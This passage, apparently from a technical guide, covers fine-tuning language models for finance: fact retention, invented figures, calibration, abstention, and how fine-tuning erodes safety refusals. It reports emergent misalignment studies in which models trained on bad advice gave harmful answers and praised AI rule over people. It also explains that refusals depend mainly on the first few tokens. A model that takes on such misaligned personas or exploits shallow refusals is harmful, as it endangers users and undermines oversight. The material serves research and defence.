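Sometimes a developer can't avoid training on new facts. Kaplan and colleagues found that self-distillation, which Hayrapetyan and colleagues used to protect financial skills, also protects known facts. As the teacher, they used a copy of the model that they had first trained briefly on known facts. Accuracy on known facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned almost as many new facts as before. LoRA and several methods that keep the weights close to their old values did much worse.

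A developer who wants to teach only a format or a task can update just the attention layers, the parts of the model that relate words to one another. In the same experiment, a model trained this way learned only 1% of the new facts and kept 93.1% accuracy on the old ones. After training on 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, where the facts were incidental, factual accuracy fell from its peak by 7.4 points with standard training, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training. Attention-only training made the answers slightly less helpful than standard training did.

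Dang and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, saving some familiar facts for the end of training. When known facts made up the last 20% of the training data, the model was nearly as accurate as one trained only on known facts. Mixing the same facts in at random worked less well, which may explain why *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that replaying old facts during fine-tuning helped only partly. Kaplan's and Dang's teams worked only with general models. Hayrapetyan and colleagues tested self-distillation in financial training, but they measured scores on financial questions, not how many old facts the models lost.

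### Invented figures in financial summaries

*When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (Li and Liu, 2026) shows that fine-tuning can make a model much worse at keeping to facts its source supports. Li and Liu fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on 1,000 examples of financial writing, then added 500 question-and-answer examples and 2,000 financial calculation exercises. They tested each version on 240 summaries, 80 of them based on real annual reports, and counted how often the model inserted a currency amount that the source did not support.

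| Model | Summaries with an invented currency amount |
|---|---|
| Original Mistral-7B-Instruct | 5.4% |
| After 1,000 examples of financial writing | 82.5% |
| After the questions and calculations as well | 90.8% |

The paper's abstract gives 98% for the last version, but its detailed results give 90.8%. When the source contained no amounts, the original model invented one in 0.8% of cases, and the fine-tuned models did so in 90 to 100%. The same figures, including "USD 3.3 billion" and an operating cash flow of "USD 1011 million", kept appearing in unrelated summaries. Li and Liu conclude that the models had memorised stock phrases, including the numbers, and inserted them regardless of the source.

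More training on calculation did not help, since computing a figure is a different skill from recognizing when to leave one out. Li and Liu also trained a version on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone, to test whether the amount of data was responsible. That version invented amounts in 64.6% of summaries, but this rate was partly due to it getting stuck repeating sentences and writing less.

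Stopping early would probably not have prevented this, because the training made only one pass through the data and used a memory-saving form of LoRA. A better precaution is to search the training answers for amounts that are missing from their source text and for any amount that recurs across unrelated companies. Outside finance, Pletenev and colleagues similarly found that models trained on data dominated by a few answers tended to fall back on them.

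### Rules from another country, standard or year

Testing what a model knows will not show whether it applies a familiar rule where that rule doesn't hold. This can happen with accounting standards, because most of the world's listed companies follow International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), while American companies follow US generally accepted accounting principles (US GAAP).

Suppose an American company buys goods for $1,000,000. At the end of 2024 it could sell them for only $700,000 after selling costs, so it writes them down to that value. At the end of 2025 it still holds the goods, and their value has recovered to $900,000. IFRS would require the company to reverse $200,000 of the write-down, which would add that amount to its 2025 profit. US GAAP forbids the reversal, so the goods stay on its books at $700,000 until it sells them.

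A model trained mostly on IFRS answers may add the $200,000 anyway. If the company's profit before tax was otherwise $500,000, the model would report $700,000, which is 40% too high. The subtraction is correct and the rule exists in IFRS, so a reviewer has to know which standard applies to the company to find the error.

*EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) measured a related kind of wrong transfer. It collected 10,490 findings from 2,595 papers in leading economics and finance journals, each with its setting and the direction of the effect. In one test, a model saw a finding from one study and had to predict the result of a comparable study elsewhere. For example, it might see how a higher subsidy affected insurance take-up in a Chinese province and then have to predict the effect on a subsidised American insurance exchange.

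Across 19 general models, average accuracy was 74.75%, but a model could score about 70% by copying the direction of the first finding. When the two findings went in different directions, accuracy fell to 44.27%, which was 11.54 points lower than on the same questions when the models were not given the first finding. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.6% on these questions, but Qwen3 8B, whose size is typical of the models that finance developers adapt, scored 13.7%.

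Lee and colleagues put the misleading finding in the prompt, so they did not measure how training data causes such errors. They also tested economic findings, which are less clear-cut than accounting rules. Three economists averaged only 47.2% on a small sample of the same conflicting cases. Even so, the gap between models suggests that a small model needs more protection against material from the wrong setting, whether it comes from training or retrieval.

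The correct answer can also depend on the date. IFRS 18, a new standard on how companies present their income statements, applies to financial years that begin on or after 1 January 2027. An answer based on the older standard is correct for a company's 2026 accounts but wrong for its 2027 accounts. If a developer trains a model on both answers without dates, the model has no basis for choosing between them.

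A language model can also appear to predict events that it remembers from its training data. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, found that models could recall exact values of key economic variables from before their training cutoff. Telling a model to ignore anything after a certain date did not prevent this, and models were good at identifying companies whose names the researchers had hidden. If an analyst asks such a model to predict 2020 earnings from a 2019 report, it may score well only because it remembers 2020. A fair test of forecasting needs events from after the cutoff of both the original model and the financial training data.

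Later information can also leak into the training examples. A developer may have a current model answer a 2019 question about an airline's prospects. The answer may be cautious because that model was trained on text about the pandemic, and the finance model would then learn to present hindsight as analysis.

### Risky financial advice and emergent misalignment

Training a model on bad advice or other bad examples in one narrow subject can make it behave harmfully across many subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) discovered this in *Emergent Misalignment* when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers containing undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of open questions unrelated to code. Some of those answers praised the idea of AI ruling over people.

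The controls help explain why. A model trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did one trained on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. The flaws alone were not enough to cause the change; it also mattered that the assistant appeared to be deceiving someone who had asked for ordinary help.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) extended the experiment to finance in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. They built three sets of harmful advice, on medicine, extreme sports and risky investments, and trained a separate model on each. They asked the models eight open-ended questions, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so that nonsense did not count.

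The fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and about 99% of their answers were coherent. An earlier 32-billion-parameter model trained on insecure code was coherent only 67% of the time. The misalignment appeared in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, under both full fine-tuning and LoRA. A single rank-1 adapter was enough to cause it. One of the eight test questions asks how to make money quickly, which is close to financial advice, but others ask about boredom, marriage or which historical figures to invite to dinner.

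The 40% is the highest result, and each training set consisted entirely of harmful advice. A bank's archive of client conversations would contain a much smaller share, so the figure does not predict what would happen to a model trained on it. The experiments also used general models and artificial examples, while a real finance-adapted model would be trained on a great deal of sound material as well. Still, they show that a developer can't assume that poor investment advice in the training data will affect only investment answers.

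The leading explanation is that the model learns a general character from the bad advice instead of a narrow rule about investments. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) used a direction found in one misaligned model's internal activity to suppress misaligned behaviour in models trained on other kinds of bad advice. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found internal features corresponding to particular characters. One, which they called a toxic persona, was an especially good predictor of whether a model would become misaligned.

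The OpenAI team also replicated the effect with other datasets and with reinforcement learning, and largely reversed it by fine-tuning the misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples. A developer who finds the problem may therefore be able to fix it, but it is still better to keep bad advice out of the answers the model learns to give. Transcripts of mis-selling can still help teach a model to recognise breaches. The developer should put the transcript in the prompt and use the reviewer's verdict as the answer, so that the model is not trained to produce the adviser's words. Betley and colleagues' security-class control suggests that this kind of context matters, though they tested it only with code.

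### The data check, in order

The developer should test what the model already knows, using the exact checkpoint they plan to train. Becker and colleagues' procedure is a practical starting point. For each factual claim, a stronger model writes five differently worded questions, and the starting model answers each one twice. The claim counts as known if at least two questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. For example, the claim that IFRS does not allow companies to value inventory by the last-in, first-out method passes if the model supports it on three questions and contradicts it on one. This threshold is lenient, and a developer may want a stricter one for rules on tax or client protection.

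Generating ten answers per claim takes a lot of compute across a large dataset. Entirely new categories do the most harm, so a developer can first group the data by subject and probe a few hundred claims from each group. If almost all the claims about a bank's own accounts are unfamiliar to the model, the whole group needs attention. If most claims in a group are familiar, removing the unfamiliar ones may be enough. Letting the model write its own training answers is not a safe shortcut. Becker and colleagues found that this did no better than standard training, because the model also repeated its own mistakes.

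The developer should tag every training example with the country, the accounting standard, the product, the type of client, and the dates between which the answer holds. This information must also appear in the prompt, since the model can't use a tag that only the developer sees. If an example asks how to value inventory whose price has recovered but doesn't name the standard, it teaches the model to assume one. The developer should add the standard or, if nobody can tell which one applies, remove the example. The developer can find missing tags by looking for similar questions with conflicting answers.

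Someone has to compare the time-sensitive claims in the training data with the current rules, because probing the model can't replace that check. If the data contains an outdated tax threshold and the model has already learned the same threshold, probing will mark the claim as known.

Interest rates, fees, tax thresholds and product terms change, so they belong in documents that the model can retrieve and the bank can replace. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), the original model answered 4% of questions about a set of new facts correctly, and 91% when the prompt contained the relevant fact. Some questions required the model to apply a fact or combine it with others, which is harder than repeating it.

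The retrieval system should use the same tags as the training data. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that a finding from the wrong setting can be worse than none. A search on behalf of an American company should therefore exclude IFRS guidance unless the user asks for a comparison.

**A qualified adviser should read a random sample of the answers** and judge whether each one is correct, suits the client described and follows the conduct rules. If the adviser finds no bad answers among *n* examples, the share of bad answers in the full set is probably below 3/*n*, with about 95% confidence. So even if a sample of 300 contains no bad answers, up to 1% of the full set could still be bad, or 380 examples in a set of 38,000. The developer should also sample separately from each source, and look more closely at answers about borrowing to invest, complex products and retirement savings, where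 bad advice costs clients most.

Automated reviewers can reduce the work but can't replace the experts. Lee and colleagues had three language models score their extracted findings, and economists reviewed a sample of 206. The economists approved 83.5% of the full sample and 86.6% of the findings that passed the automated filter. The filter removed about a quarter of the sample, but the economists approved roughly three-quarters of the findings it removed.

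## Teaching the model to recognise questions it cannot answer

Even with clean training data, a finance model will get questions about facts it never learned, and clients will leave out details that the answer depends on. The model should abstain in both cases, so it needs a reasonable estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Most language models overestimate this likelihood, and ordinary fine-tuning can almost eliminate "I don't know" responses.

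### Measuring overconfidence

A developer can ask the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, or the developer can calculate it from the probabilities the model gave to the words in its answer. Some commercial services don't provide those probabilities.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence and accuracy differ. The developer sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, finds the gap in each group, and averages the gaps:

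ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ ÷ *N*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where *n*ₘ is the number of answers in group *m* and *N* is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 95% confidence and gets 45 right, which is 75%. It gives another 40 with 60% confidence and gets 24 right, which is 60%. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.12. If a paper reports only average confidence and overall accuracy, the difference between them is the lowest the ECE can be, because overconfidence in one group can cancel underconfidence in another.

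A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence figures do not help users separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time has an ECE of zero. Researchers therefore also test selective answering, in which the model answers some questions and abstains on the rest. They measure its coverage, the share of questions it answers, and its accuracy on those questions.

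The right coverage depends on what a wrong answer costs. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 4, and abstaining scores 0. If the probability of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 4,

so answering pays only when *p* is above 80%. A model that claims 90% confidence expects to gain half a point per answer. If it is actually right 60% of the time, it loses 0.6 − 1.6 = −1 point per answer on average, and would do better by never answering.

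More generally, if a wrong answer loses *k* points, answering raises the expected score when *p* is above *k* ÷ (1 + *k*). This threshold is 50% when *k* is 1 and 95% when *k* is 19.

### Financial questions with a missing premise

Dai and colleagues built RealFin from practice material for the CFA exams in English and the certified accountants' exam in Chinese. Of its 2,020 questions, 1,178 are complete and 842 lack information needed to reach a single answer. Two annotators made the incomplete questions by removing an economic assumption, a method (such as how to depreciate an asset), a contractual limit, or the applicable standard. They then checked that each question still read naturally but no longer had a unique answer.

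Dai and colleagues tested 15 models: five general models, five finance models, and five reasoning models, including the finance model DianJin-R1. They first scored the incomplete questions with the original answer key, so a model could get credit for an answer that the question no longer supported. In English, all five general models scored higher on the incomplete questions than on the complete ones. GPT-5.1-mini, for example, rose from 80.6% to 89.0%. The researchers conclude that the models replaced the missing information with a common assumption that happened to match the key.

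One question was about what an auditor should do after finding a misstatement caused by fraud, but it didn't name the auditing standard. In English, GPT-5.1-mini chose the two actions in the answer key with 85% confidence. The team attributes this to the model assuming the international standard. In Chinese, it chose all four actions with 91% confidence.

The team then replaced the correct option with "none of the above". For eight models with public weights, it also checked whether the explanation identified the missing premise. The results cover 367 English and 175 Chinese questions, and all figures are percentages:

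| Model | Chose "none": English | Chose "none": Chinese | Named the premise: English | Named the premise: Chinese | Stated confidence: English | Stated confidence: Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fin-R1-7B | 84.5 | 77.7 | 42.5 | 41.1 | 93.8 | 90.3 |
| XuanYuan3-70B | 84.7 | 61.7 | 8.4 | 5.1 | 92.9 | 87.9 |
| DianJin-R1-32B | 88.3 | 77.7 | 29.2 | 5.7 | 93.7 | 77.8 |
| CFGPT2-7B | 75.2 | 54.9 | 8.5 | 11.4 | 82.6 | 81.0 |
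| DISC-FinLLM-13B | 12.3 | 20.0 | 2.3 | 18.9 | 24.2 | 65.2 |
| FinGPT-7B | 3.5 | not tested | 0.0 | not tested | 50.3 | not tested |
| GPT-OSS-20B (general) | 86.6 | 67.4 | 12.3 | 4.0 | 90.7 | 79.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (general) | 89.1 | 84.6 | 20.7 | 1.1 | 95.7 | 91.5 |

In English, Fin-R1's stated confidence was about 9 points above its accuracy at choosing the option and 51 points above its accuracy at naming the premise. The larger gap matters more to an adviser, who has to know what to ask the client next.

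The two measures may differ partly because of how the test works. "None of the above" is also correct when a question can be answered but the right answer isn't listed. One of the paper's examples of an incomplete question asks which feature gives a partnership pass-through taxation, but that question seems to have a definite answer. A model could work out the answer, fail to find it among the options and correctly choose "none", with no missing premise to name. If the dataset contains many questions like this, the naming scores are too low.

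The results also can't show what financial fine-tuning did to any of these models. XuanYuan3 has ten times as many parameters as Fin-R1 and comes from Llama 3 rather than Qwen2.5, and the team tested neither against its starting model. Dai and colleagues credit Fin-R1's result to reinforcement learning with GRPO. But DianJin-R1-32B, which also comes from Qwen2.5, had GRPO training too and is more than four times as large as Fin-R1. It named the premise in only 29.2% of English cases and 5.7% of Chinese ones, so something else in Fin-R1's training or data must matter too.

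The two GPT-OSS models show the effect of size better because they belong to the same family. The larger one named the premise more often in English (20.7% against 12.3%) but less often in Chinese (1.1% against 4.0%), so using a larger model does not reliably fix the problem.

Fin-R1 often identified the missing condition but still wrote another 200 to 300 tokens about hypothetical cases. Some other models expressed uncertainty by selecting several options, which gives a client no usable answer.

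In the full comparison, the five general models chose "none of the above" less often than the best finance models did, averaging 65.5% in English and 39.6% in Chinese. The paper's figures are inconsistent, so this comparison needs caution. Both GPT-OSS models and DianJin-R1 each have the same score with the original answer key as with "none of the above", to two decimal places and in both languages, which is very unlikely if the scores come from separate tests. GPT-5.1-mini's overall score on the complete Chinese questions is 80.8%, but its scores by topic average about 59%. A developer should recalculate any figure from the public dataset before relying on it.

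### Economic findings without their setting

Lee and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 860 finance and 947 economics questions about the direction of an effect in a published study. They removed the description of the study's setting, such as the country, period and market conditions, and added "Unknown" as a possible answer. GPT-4o chose "Unknown" for only 9.4% of the finance questions and 6.8% of the economics questions.

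Some of the other answers were reasonable guesses. In a related test of 19 models on 273 findings, average accuracy was 68.0% without the setting and 73.6% with it, so models can often predict a result from general knowledge. Answering at 68% accuracy is reasonable if a mistake does as much harm as a correct answer does good, but not if it does four times as much harm. The instructions did not specify how to weigh mistakes against correct answers, so the low rate of "Unknown" shows that the models strongly tended to answer, but not how many of their answers were unjustified.

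Lee and colleagues also measured GPT-4o's calibration with the setting restored. In finance, its ECE was 0.839 on questions where the study had found no significant effect. This figure exaggerates the miscalibration because the questions were selected by their true answer. Suppose a model says "positive" with 80% confidence every time and is right 80% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated overall, but on the 20% of questions it gets wrong, its confidence is 80% and its accuracy is zero. The figure still shows that GPT-4o rarely predicted a null result, which is a weakness in a tool that summarises financial research. GPT-4o is a general model from 2024, so the test doesn't measure the effect of financial training.

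### How training removes and restores abstention

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *CalibraRL* how training only on questions with answers affects a general model's willingness to abstain. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in several ways and tested them on three sets of general factual questions. Every prompt included five Wikipedia passages and an instruction to say "I don't know" unless the model was confident.

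The table shows what Llama did with every 100 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The shares are calculated from the paper's published scores. The last two columns show the score under the rule above, each with a different penalty for a wrong answer.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score if a wrong answer costs 1 | Score if a wrong answer costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
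| None | 27.5 | 36.6 | 36.0 | −9 | −119 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on answers | 43.6 | 56.1 | 0.3 | −13 | −181 |
| Reinforcement learning, 1 for right and 0 otherwise | 49.5 | 50.5 | 0.1 | −1 | −152 |
| Examples of "I don't know" (R-Tuning) | 22.3 | 14.0 | 63.7 | 8 | −34 |
| Reinforcement learning, −1 for wrong and 0 for abstaining (TruthRL) | 33.7 | 19.4 | 46.9 | 14 | −44 |
| CalibraRL | 26.5 | 12.1 | 61.4 | 14 | −22 |

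Supervised fine-tuning on answers cut abstention from 36% to 0.3%, even though the prompt still included an instruction to abstain. Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers alone had the same effect. DianJin-R1 used the same accuracy reward, so the experiment supports the concern that this reward encourages guessing. Fin-R1's good result on RealFin does not rule this out, because the listed options included "none of the above". A client's question comes without that option, so the model has to point out the problem itself.

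The simplest way to restore a model's ability to abstain is to add training examples that answer "I don't know". In a method called R-Tuning, the developer asks the starting model every training question, keeps the reference answer where the model can answer, and replaces it with an admission of ignorance where it can't. The developer then trains the model on both kinds of example. In this test, R-Tuning cut wrong answers to 14.0%, but the model also gave fewer right answers than it did before any training. Gekhman and colleagues found a similar drawback when they replaced unfamiliar facts with "I don't know".

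Reinforcement learning can instead score a wrong answer lower than no answer. TruthRL gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. These rewards don't depend on how confident the model was when it answered wrongly or how easy the question was when it abstained.

CalibraRL adjusts both rewards. For each question, the model writes a group of responses, and each response that attempts an answer receives

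reward = 2*y* − 1 − 0.5(*c* − *y*)²,

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the average probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for confidence that doesn't match the outcome. A wrong answer with 90% confidence receives −1.41, and one with 30% confidence receives −1.05. A right answer receives 1.00 (rounded) at 90% confidence and 0.76 at 30%.

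The reward for abstaining depends on how the model's other attempts at the same question turned out. The method starts by treating every level of accuracy as equally likely, then uses the right and wrong attempts to calculate *q*, the probability that the model's accuracy on this question is below 50%. Each abstention receives

reward = 0.5(2*q* − 1).

If the model makes five attempts and only one is right, *q* is 0.89 and the reward for abstaining is 0.39. If four are right, *q* is 0.11 and the reward is −0.39, because the model could probably have answered. GRPO then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely. If every response in a group is an abstention, they all receive the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question. A developer who makes a model too cautious may therefore find it hard to reverse this with more training.

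CalibraRL had the highest accuracy on answered questions for both models on all three question sets. It also improved calibration, though the remaining error was still high. Llama's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.318 to 0.193 on Natural Questions and from 0.433 to 0.348 on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents.

On Natural Questions, CalibraRL gave 7.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than TruthRL, but also 7.2 fewer right ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalised. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and declining to answer earns 0, the two methods are about equal. If a wrong answer loses 4 points instead, CalibraRL is clearly better than TruthRL, but a model that never answered would beat them both. With that penalty, a model must be right on 80% of the questions it answers to break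 even. CalibraRL was right on only 68.7%. On TriviaQA, an easier set, it was right on 80.3% and just broke even.

The default settings partly explain the shortfall, since they use 50% accuracy as the threshold. A bank that needs 80% should raise the threshold and increase the penalty for wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues tried a threshold of 75%, and accuracy improved on Natural Questions, but the setting made little consistent difference on the other two datasets.

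Llama's average accuracy on answered questions was 60.1% when it was trained on "I don't know" examples before CalibraRL, compared with 68.7% with CalibraRL alone. Combining the two methods therefore doesn't necessarily combine their benefits. The behaviour also transferred unevenly between subjects. After training on TriviaQA, Llama still gave more right than wrong answers on Natural Questions, but more wrong than right on HotpotQA. A model trained to decline trivia questions it can't answer may still guess at tax questions, so the training should include financial questions of the kind it will face. Zhang and colleagues used no financial questions, so their results don't show how well the method would work on them.

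### Announcing the scoring rule in the prompt

A developer who can't retrain a model can still tell it how its answers will be scored. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt that asks for an answer with a confidence score, announces the points for each outcome, and lists principles such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. A right answer usually earns 1 point, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0.4. If *p* is the probability that its answer is right, a model that maximised its expected score would answer only when *p* − (1 − *p*) is more than 0.4, or *p* is above 70%.

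To find out how often caution was needless, the team asked the model for its best guess after every abstention. The test used PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many about obscure subjects. For GPT-5 mini, the published rates work out as follows per 100 questions:

| Method | Answered, right | Answered, wrong | Abstained, guess right | Abstained, guess wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 45 | 52 | 0 | 3 |
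| Permission to say "I don't know" | 23 | 6 | 26 | 45 |
| I-CALM | 36 | 20 | 9 | 35 |
| Cut-off on stated confidence | 38 | 18 | 8 | 35 |

I-CALM removed more than half of the wrong answers and withheld about 9 right ones. The simplest alternative, asking for a confidence score and discarding answers below a cut-off, did slightly better when the cut-off was chosen to give the same coverage. But I-CALM beat the cut-off on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On Llama, it kept 80.5% of the right answers, compared with 63.9% for the cut-off, though more than half of the answers Llama gave were still wrong.

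Zong and colleagues regard the plain permission to say "I don't know" as too cautious, because GPT-5 mini then answered only 29% of the questions. But under a stricter scoring rule, where a wrong answer loses 4 points and abstaining scores 0, the plain permission scores about −3 per 100 questions, compared with −35 for the confidence cut-off and −44 for I-CALM. A bank that reads only the paper's summary measures could therefore choose the wrong prompt for its own risks.

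The announced points also do not precisely control the model's behaviour. In a version without the principles, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 left the share of wrong answers at about 42%, although answering was now worthwhile only above 99% confidence. When the team raised the reward for abstaining to 40, a model that maximised its score would never have answered, because even a certain right answer earned only 1. GPT-5 mini became more cautious but still gave 68% of the right answers it was capable of.

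### When the wording causes the abstention

Given the same permission to say "I don't know", Gemini answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini 29% and Llama 0.2%. Llama got about a third of the questions right without that permission, so the permission made it withhold nearly all the correct answers it could give. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the same Llama model abstained on only 36% of Natural Questions after a similar instruction. That experiment used different questions, and its prompts included passages that could contain the answer, so wording does not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap is a reason not to treat an abstention rate as a fixed property of a model.

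Small parts of a prompt also matter. When Zong and colleagues removed the request for a confidence score from I-CALM, GPT-5 mini's coverage fell from 56% to 25%. When they removed the announced points, it rose to 76%. Dai and colleagues estimate that asking five finance models for strictly structured output lowered their accuracy by 3 to 4%.

It is easy to mistake the effect of a prompt for the effect of fine-tuning. Suppose a developer tests the original model with a bare question and the finance-adapted model with a system prompt that says "do not guess". If the adapted model abstains more often, the developer can't tell whether it learned anything about the limits of its knowledge. The developer should run both models with the same prompts, including one that doesn't mention abstention, and compare how many correct answers each model withholds at the same coverage.

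### Applying these methods to a finance model

RealFin tests whether a model recognises that a question lacks information, while the CalibraRL and I-CALM experiments test whether it recognises that it lacks the knowledge to answer. A model can have one ability without the other, so training it to say "I don't know" about obscure companies may not teach it to ask which country a taxpayer lives in. None of the training or prompting results above come from financial questions, so a developer has to test the methods on such questions before relying on them.

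To teach the model to recognise missing information, the developer can build pairs of training questions, as Dai and colleagues did for their test. One version of a question specifies that an American company reports under US GAAP and asks whether it can reverse an inventory write-down after prices recover. The training answer is no. The other version leaves out the country and the standard, and its training answer explains that IFRS requires the reversal and US GAAP forbids it, then asks which standard applies. The model needs both versions because a model trained only on incomplete questions may learn to ask for clarification every time.

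Dai and colleagues suggest following this with reinforcement learning that rewards the model for naming what is missing and penalises guesses and excessive reasoning. They did not train a model this way. For an incomplete question, a reply that gives a figure could lose 4 points, a bare "I can't answer that" could score 0, and a reply that names the missing standard could earn 1. Complete questions would need the same penalty for wrong answers and no reward for abstaining.

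For questions the model lacks the knowledge to answer, a confidence cut-off is the best starting point because it requires no training and performed well compared with I-CALM. The developer should first agree with the people responsible for compliance how serious each kind of mistake is. A wrong branch opening time and a wrong pension tax limit do different amounts of harm, so they need different cut-offs. The developer then sets each cut-off using the model's measured accuracy on financial questions it has not trained on, rather than its stated confidence. For example, if answers must be at least 80% accurate, those given with 90% confidence fail the requirement if only 60% of them are right.

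These checks need enough questions to be reliable. If 18 of 20 answers above the cut-off are right, the measured accuracy is 90%, but with 95% confidence the true accuracy could be as low as 72%. If 180 of 200 are right, the lower limit is about 86%, which meets the 80% requirement. A developer who tries many cut-offs on the same questions and keeps the best one will overstate its accuracy, so the chosen cut-off needs to be tested on new questions. Zong and colleagues describe acceptance rules that account for such repeated testing.

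The developer also has to repeat the whole process after every later round of training. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, supervised fine-tuning on ordinary answers eliminated nearly all of Llama's abstentions, so even a small update with new exam questions could undo the work.

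## Why financial fine-tuning weakens refusals, and how to protect them during training

Fine-tuning on ordinary answers can weaken a model's refusals as well as its abstentions, even when the training data contains nothing harmful. In an early study of this problem, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two aligned models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, on public collections of everyday requests with helpful answers. They sent each fine-tuned model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, had GPT-4 score the answers for harm from 1 to 5, and counted the answers that scored 5.

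One pass of training on a collection called Alpaca raised that share from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A second collection, Dolly, did slightly less damage. The team trained Llama with the officially recommended settings and kept the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) the same before and after, so neither careless settings nor a changed prompt explains the result. A higher learning rate and smaller batches generally increased the damage.

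In every test with harmless data, refusals weakened most for malware, political campaigning, economic harm, and fraud and deception. The last two matter most to a bank. The researchers suggest that the models' original safety training may have covered these four categories less thoroughly, but they did not test this.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-supported explanation for why fine-tuning weakens refusals. Aligned models begin nearly all their refusals with the same few phrases. Llama-2-7B-Chat, for example, opened 96.1% of its responses to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

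Those openings account for most of the model's safety. The pretrained version of Llama-2-7B, which had no refusal training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. Starting each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced that to 2.1%. A pretrained model has already learned how a sentence like that usually continues, so safety training can succeed by changing little more than the opening.

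The team then compared the aligned and pretrained models token by token through a set of harmful answers. Their predictions differed greatly for the first few tokens and much less after that. The probability of a harmful answer is

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening),

and safety training had mainly lowered the first term. Suppose an aligned model has a 1% chance of starting to explain how to disguise drug money as restaurant sales, and a 95% chance of finishing once it has started. The overall risk is just under 1%. If financial fine-tuning raises the first figure to 20%, the overall risk becomes 19%, although the model is no more likely than before to finish what it starts. Financial training examples nearly all begin by answering the question, so they push the opening in this direction.

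Safety training leaves what a model writes after the opening of its answer almost unchanged, because the training rarely includes harmful openings. People who write example answers do not start by helping a criminal and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that almost always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful continuation that training could penalise.

More recent work suggests that standard methods still have this weakness. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard direct preference optimisation (DPO) with a version that trains the model in stages. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe answers 2.7 times as strongly between their 20th and 100th tokens. Staged training is most useful to developers who start from a pretrained model and must also do the alignment training.

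### Similar data, new answers and drifting weights

Shallow refusals explain why a little training can do so much damage, but not why some harmless datasets do more damage than others. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the damage depends on how closely the fine-tuning data resembles the data used to teach the model to refuse. Developers of aligned models seldom publish their safety data, so the team aligned its own Llama-2 models with safety examples that were either very similar or very dissimilar to the later fine-tuning task, as measured by the model's internal representations of the text.

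Models whose safety data resembled the fine-tuning data usually lost more of their refusals. With harmless fine-tuning data, the largest difference was 10.33 percentage points. The team suggests that a model learns to refuse within a narrow range of text, and further training on similar text then overwrites what it learned.

The amount of safety data often mattered more than its similarity. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 44.7% of requests if it had learned from 5,000 similar safety examples, 39.7% with 5,000 dissimilar ones, and 32.3% with the full set of about 7,700. With only 1,000 examples, a random selection did worse than either the similar or the dissimilar one, and in one test with harmful fine-tuning data, the dissimilar set did worse than the similar one. None of the data was financial, and small differences deserve little weight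 because the main results include no range across repeated training runs.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that the answers in the training data also affect how much safety is lost. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the Alpaca and Dolly questions, once with the original answers and once with answers the model had written itself. The self-written answers reduced safety far less. They conclude that the new content or format of the data causes most of the loss, rather than the fine-tuning process itself.

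This finding and Hsiung and colleagues' finding that similar data does more harm can both be true, because the two studies measured different kinds of similarity. Hsiung and colleagues compared the fine-tuning data with the earlier safety data, while Fraser and colleagues compared the training answers with what the model would have written anyway. Financial data may often resemble the safety data but contain answers the model would not have written. For example, a question about how companies hide losses is close to a request for help with accounting fraud, and the answer in the training set is written in the style of a textbook.

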